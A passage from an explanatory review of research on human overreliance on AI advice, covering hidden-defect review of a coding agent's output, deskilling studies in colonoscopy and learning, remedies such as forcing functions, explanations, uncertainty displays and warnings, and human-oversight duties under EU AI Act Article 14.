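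The researchers also tried to combine people's answers with the models' automatically, for example by using whichever answer came with more confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human answer. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below using the more accurate source alone, so confidence was a weak guide to which answer to use.

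### Where review of an agent's work breaks down

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that tracked each step of the review process. They had 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed an automatic check and one with a hidden defect that passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

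In one task, for example, the program had to calculate a customer's balance, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task did not reveal the error, and neither did testing a cancelled charge, though that was a sensible test. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error, because the balance would not be zero as it should.

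The table shows how far participants got in the 71 tasks with hidden defects and usable results.

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Obtained evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
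| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without completing every earlier step. Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not realise what it meant.

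Participants fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Dissanayake and colleagues attribute this improvement to participants choosing more relevant checks and interpreting the results better. The evidence for better interpretation is stronger. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the increases in how often participants did relevant checks and found evidence of a defect were not. When participants had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

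Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before the second round, and one said that a surprising failure had made them suspect a trap. Because every participant got this feedback, the improvement may have come from it, from practice or from both. People seldom get such feedback in ordinary work, where a hidden defect may cause no trouble for months.

Participants' confidence was a poor sign of how well they had checked. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same in both rounds, even though they learned of their mistakes in between. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but this doesn't prove that slower review catches more errors, because fixing a defect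 also takes time.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the failure. This fits the idea that effort falls as a system appears reliable, but the 1 of 11 result comes from just six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after seeing a visible failure.

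A third of the tasks contained a hidden defect and another third contained a visible one. A good agent would make far fewer mistakes on tasks this simple, and people would probably miss a larger share of them. On the other hand, professional programmers usually know their own software and can run more thorough tests. The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends as much on which defects were chosen as on the people.

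### When a better AI gives a worse result

If people check less because they think an AI is good, overestimating it could cancel out its improvements. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when this would happen. In their model, a worker has *C* hours to spend on similar projects. Each project takes *t*₀ hours to set up. The AI then attempts it, and the worker spends *t* hours reviewing and correcting the result. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*αs*), where *s* is its scale (how large and powerful it is) and *α* is how much that scale helps with this kind of work. If the AI fails, the worker corrects the result with probability 1 − e^(−*t*), whatever kind of error it made. The expected number of successful projects is therefore

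*C* / (*t*₀ + *t*) × (1 − e^(−*αs* − *t*))

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows *s* but may be wrong about *α*, and chooses *t* to get as many successes as possible.

A worker who judges *α* correctly is never worse off with a better AI, because they reduce their review time by the right amount. A worker who underestimates *α* also gains as the AI improves, but spends too long on each project. Overestimating *α* does more damage. If the worker overestimates it by a large enough factor, a better AI leads to fewer successes over some range, and at some point the worker would do better without AI.

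To see how, suppose the worker has 400 hours and each project takes four hours to set up. An hour of review corrects about 63% of the AI's failures. The table compares a worker who judges the AI correctly with one who overestimates *α* by a factor of about 2.3. (The figures are invented, but the results follow from the model.)

| AI's true success rate | Rate the overconfident worker expects | Overconfident worker's review time per project | Overconfident worker's successes | Well-informed worker's successes |
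|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.9 hours | 58 | 58 |
| 20% | 40% | 1.3 hours | 59 | 60 |
| 50% | 80% | None | 50 | 65 |
| 80% | 98% | None | 80 | 80 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 20% to 50%, the overconfident worker stops reviewing and completes 100 projects, but only half succeed. The loss disappears once the AI is good enough that the well-informed worker stops reviewing too. The paradox therefore applies to AI systems that still need checking but succeed often enough that people may stop checking them.

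The model assumes a failed project earns nothing but does no further harm. With the figures above, the worker does best to stop reviewing once the AI succeeds 80% of the time, which would be reckless for prescriptions. If failures did further harm, the worker should review for longer, and overestimating the AI would do more damage. The model also leaves out fatigue and the difficulty of spotting rare errors. It assumes the worker is as able to correct the AI's failures as their own, though many of the AI's failures may come on work that is hard for people too.

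Qi and Wang did not test their model on real workers, but they cite evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed afterwards that they had saved time. That trial used tools from early 2025 and measured beliefs about speed, not about how often the AI was right. Qi and Wang also argue that such misjudgments can last, because AI models change often and their performance varies between tasks. In Qi and Wang's model, however, the worker never learns from results. Programmers in the experiment on hidden defects did improve after seeing their results, although they remained just as confident.

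### Do people lose the skill to check?

Reviewers also need to know the work well enough to recognise an error. Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they do not practise, so automation can weaken the abilities that an operator needs when the machine fails. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the United States said they were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

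The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after (Sánchez). The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

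The doctors may have found fewer adenomas for other reasons. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after doctors began using AI, so a heavier workload could explain the drop. Doctors used AI in 734 of the later colonoscopies. If they tended to choose the patients most likely to have adenomas, the other patients would have had fewer to find.

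Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill, because they were still using AI for other patients at the time. A doctor who is used to being alerted to growths may scan the screen less widely on a day without alerts, but return to the old habit after they stop using AI altogether. Researchers have to test people after they have stopped using AI to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary drop in performance.

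*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors in Norway performed in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

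| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found no sign that the doctors had gained or lost skill. The less experienced doctors' overall rate of finding growths was higher in the last phase than in the first, but this increase largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The three who had found the fewest growths at the start performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

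The trial can't rule out a modest loss, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose a habit. The less experienced doctors were still learning their job during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect in Poland may have been temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, even though it was still in use.

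Someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguishes this from losing a skill and stresses that the effects of AI depend on how people use it. Training with AI can also help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. However, they studied only six doctors and did not assign them at random.

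Randomised experiments outside medicine have measured learning more directly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody could use AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students with the ordinary chatbot had learned less from the practice, rather than losing mathematics they already knew, and their good practice scores would have hidden this from anyone who did not test them without AI.

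In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among programmers. They gave 52 people, most of them early in their careers, tasks that used an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster. On a quiz immediately afterwards, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without AI, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The study did not test whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice.

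A gap in that skill could affect how well people supervise agents. In the experiment on hidden defects, participants who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the pattern suggests that people learn to check an agent's code by learning to program, not just by using agents.

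## What reduces overreliance

Learning a subject well enough to catch an AI's mistakes can take years, so researchers have looked for quicker remedies. Some prepare the user, for example by warning them about errors. Others change how the advice is presented, or change the conditions of the task by paying people for accuracy or telling them afterwards whether they were right.

### Better choices or just less reliance

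The easiest way to stop people from following wrong advice is to put them off all advice. A good remedy makes them reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting much of the right advice. Suppose a remedy raises accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong (*q*₀) by *g* points, but lowers accuracy on the cases it gets right (*q*₁) by *c* points. It improves overall accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *g* > *a* × *c*

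where *a* is again the probability that the AI is right. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, *g* only has to be larger than *c*, so a remedy can do well there and still make people less accurate with a more reliable AI.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that pushes people to think before they can accept advice. In one version, people give their own answer before they see the advice. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

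Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

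| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong but hardly changed overall accuracy. The figures imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to 67%. People became better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, though, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by two or three percentage points.

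The result also depends on what counts as following the AI. When the researchers considered the whole answer, including the replacement, forcing reduced how often participants followed wrong advice only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so answering first may be no better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but did not like them significantly less.

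Answering first may work mainly by giving people confidence in their own view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, across 27 participants, in which a person's initial answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjustment for whether the AI was right. For someone with an even chance of switching, one more point would reduce the chance to 37%. Being less likely to switch is useful if confident people are usually right, but Jones's participants were often wrong when they felt sure.

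Forcing has also failed outright. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. None of the three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations, and this was particularly true for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions other research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

### Making advice harder to copy

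*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether changing how AI advice is presented helps people who have already answered on their own. All 400 participants answered each of two hard logic questions from a law school admission test before seeing advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong. Some saw the ordinary advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, with the model's less certain words highlighted, or with only the reasoning and no final answer. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

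| Advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People who saw the ordinary advice switched to wrong answers more than half the time, even after committing to an answer. Not all of this was overreliance, because participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't reduce accuracy.

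Bo and colleagues conclude that the disclaimer worked best, but the evidence for this is weak. They judged each version by dividing the first column by the second, and this ratio can be high for a version that only discourages people from taking advice. Someone who follows 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice scores 2.0, higher than the disclaimer's 1.62, despite ignoring most of the right advice. The disclaimer improved the ratio significantly (*p* = .04), but neither of the two underlying changes quite reached significance. No version significantly changed how many questions people got right. Bo and colleagues also point out that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer.

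In a second task, participants guessed how many beans were in a jar, and no version significantly improved the ratio. One version left out the final figure, so people had to finish the calculation themselves. They took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess, and many didn't use it. This version mostly reduced reliance on all advice. The share who moved at all towards a helpful estimate fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards an unhelpful one fell from 85% to 57%.

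### When an explanation is worth checking

An explanation could help more cheaply if it made mistakes easier to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. In the simplest case, a check that finds and fixes every error is worth

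(1 − *a*) × *B*

where *B* is the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth $5 and the AI is wrong one time in five, the check is worth $1 of effort. If the AI is wrong one time in 20, it is worth only 25 cents. As an AI improves, checking therefore has to become easier or people will reasonably do less of it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the exits of mazes with the help of a simulated AI, which suggested the wrong exit in about a fifth of the mazes. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could see the mistake by following the path.

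In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the highlighted path followed fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. The path made no clear difference in smaller mazes. Replacing it with written directions ("left, left, up") removed the benefit, because the directions took much more work to check. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for being right, as the account predicts.

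The results from the large mazes are among the best evidence that a display can improve people's choices instead of just lowering reliance. But the mazes were an unusually favourable case, because every wrong explanation contained an error that people could see without special knowledge. A chatbot can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer. Showing people more of the working can still help if they can follow it. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which showing people part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, and showing them the complete solution reduced it more.

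### Explanations people can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems their participants would struggle to check in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

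| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer improves their judgment. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between the two columns, and the model's full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided explanation did. Only the argument for the answer led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, and the increase was about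 four points. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation.

The two-sided version still looks promising, because it was the only one that clearly led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. People were also poor judges of whether they had been helped. When they rated the model's full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, of which 44% were wrong.

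In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test whether explanations mislead people by making an AI seem more competent. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

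Participants who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and gave it more of the responsibility for the result. Both attitudes were associated with changing more right answers to wrong ones. Matschak and colleagues describe this as a hidden drawback of transparency that partly offsets its benefits.

However, only the explanations were randomly assigned. Participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility after the task, so those who had often followed it may have called it competent to make sense of having done so. The explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches, which with 200 people could easily be due to chance. Perceived transparency was about as strongly related to helpful switches (0.174) as to harmful ones (0.173), which suggests that people who saw the AI as more transparent relied on it more in general, not just when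 it was wrong.

Showing people more than one answer is another way to make advice less one-sided. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people a model's top two answers to 122 low-confidence questions. Their accuracy was 17.4 points higher than without help on the questions the model got right, and 5.3 points higher, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but the two answers did no measurable harm when the model was wrong and raised accuracy by about 10 points overall.

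### Showing uncertainty

An AI could also tell people which answers to doubt. In Bo's experiment, highlighting the less certain words reduced switching to wrong answers by 18 points and to right ones by 14, though only the first change was statistically significant. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the ordinary advice. One likely problem is that the colours were based on the probability the model gave each word, with pink for below about 61% and red for below about 37%. A word can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, as with "big" and "large", even when the model would state the same fact either way.

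Buçinca and colleagues tried a simpler message that gave the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. It made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and others in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions.

An accurate confidence score doesn't always change whether a person should follow an AI's answer. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, and an AI is right 85% of the time overall. If the AI is right on 90% of the questions it marks as certain and 65% of those it marks as uncertain, the person should follow it on both. If it is instead right on 95% of the certain questions and 45% of the uncertain ones, and a fifth of the questions are uncertain, the person should use their own answers for that fifth. Their accuracy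 would then rise from 85% to 88%. Displays of uncertainty therefore help most when they identify the questions that the person is more likely than the AI to get right, and the person knows this.

### "Look harder" or "do this"

An AI can also direct people's attention without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of help with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments. Participants also played games without help.

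Both signals led to better play than no help. Telling players the best move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves. Flags improved play less at the critical moment, but players played better afterward. Flags also suited experts more than novices, giving experts over 70% of the benefit of being told the move.

Poulidis and colleagues think the recommended moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. Alternatively, a very strong move may lead to a position the player would not have chosen and doesn't understand, so they could struggle even if they were trying as hard as before.

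These recommendations were highly accurate, so following them wasn't overreliance. The experiment suggests using flags to avoid overreliance when an AI is less accurate, because a flag gives people no answer to copy. People could still make omission errors if they stopped looking closely whenever no flag appeared. A flag is also little use to someone who lacks the time or skill to work out the answer, such as a pilot about to collide with another plane, who needs an instruction.

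### Warnings about AI errors

Warnings are meant to change how people respond to AI advice without changing the advice. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. They reused their earlier task of diagnosing a fictitious disease, in which the AI was always wrong on one kind of image. Participants classified 60 images with the AI's advice, then 25 without it. The table shows their error rates on the kind of image the AI got wrong.

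| Experiment | What people were told | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
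| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stating the error rate protects people better than stating the accuracy. The group averages fit this conclusion, but the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant. The clearest difference was between people who were told that 20% of the advice was wrong and people who were told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI's advice.

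The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment but barely changed them in the third while people had the AI's help. Across both experiments, participants using the AI made errors on about 24% of these images if they had been warned and about 32% if they had not. So the warning probably helps a little, but people with an AI still made far more errors than people without one.

The warning's lasting effect is also uncertain. In the third experiment, unwarned participants made significantly more errors after the AI was removed than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute see this as evidence that the warning protected participants. But when they compared the two groups directly, the difference in error rates (15% for warned participants and 24% for unwarned) was not statistically significant.

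A warning takes a few seconds to read, and it didn't seem to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on the images the AI got right. But people could usually classify these images without help, so they could have ignored good advice and still been right. The experiments therefore can't show whether a warning would make people less accurate when they need the AI.

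### Feedback, payment, training and dissent

Other remedies change the conditions in which people receive advice, or train them beforehand. Feedback made Jones's participants warier of an assistant that had been unreliable, but more willing to follow wrong advice from one that had been reliable. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones when they received both payment and feedback. With payment alone, Marcoccia's participants were still much less accurate than people without AI. Wrong advice still misled the doctors in Qazi's trial, even though they had all been trained in AI literacy. In one of Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, a single dissenting adviser made people reject more good advice without measurably helping them resist bad advice.

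Of these, payment with feedback has the best evidence that it helps people tell right advice from wrong. Feedback is hard to provide where nobody knows the right answer at the time. A hospital could provide some by regularly giving radiologists old scans with a known diagnosis to read, though this would take time they would otherwise spend on patients.

### Human oversight in EU law

Some of these remedies may soon matter legally. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

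The duty was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

A common objection is that being aware of automation bias doesn't remove it. A person can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Vicente and Matute's third experiment is good evidence for the objection. Over 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They still misclassified about a third of the images that the AI got wrong, compared with 4% for people working alone.

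The objection applies most strongly to a company that meets its duty with a paragraph in the manual, and less to Article 14 as a whole, which also requires that people can understand and override the system. But Vicente and Matute note that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. One company could therefore claim to meet the duty with a warning, and another with a display that makes errors easy to see.

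For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. The second person adds more if they judge the images before seeing the AI's answer, since two people who start from the same wrong match may well make the same mistake.

Regulators could also ask companies to measure how well oversight works. A company could mix cases with known answers into the overseers' ordinary work and record how many of the AI's errors they catch. It would also have to record how many of its correct answers they reject, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error.
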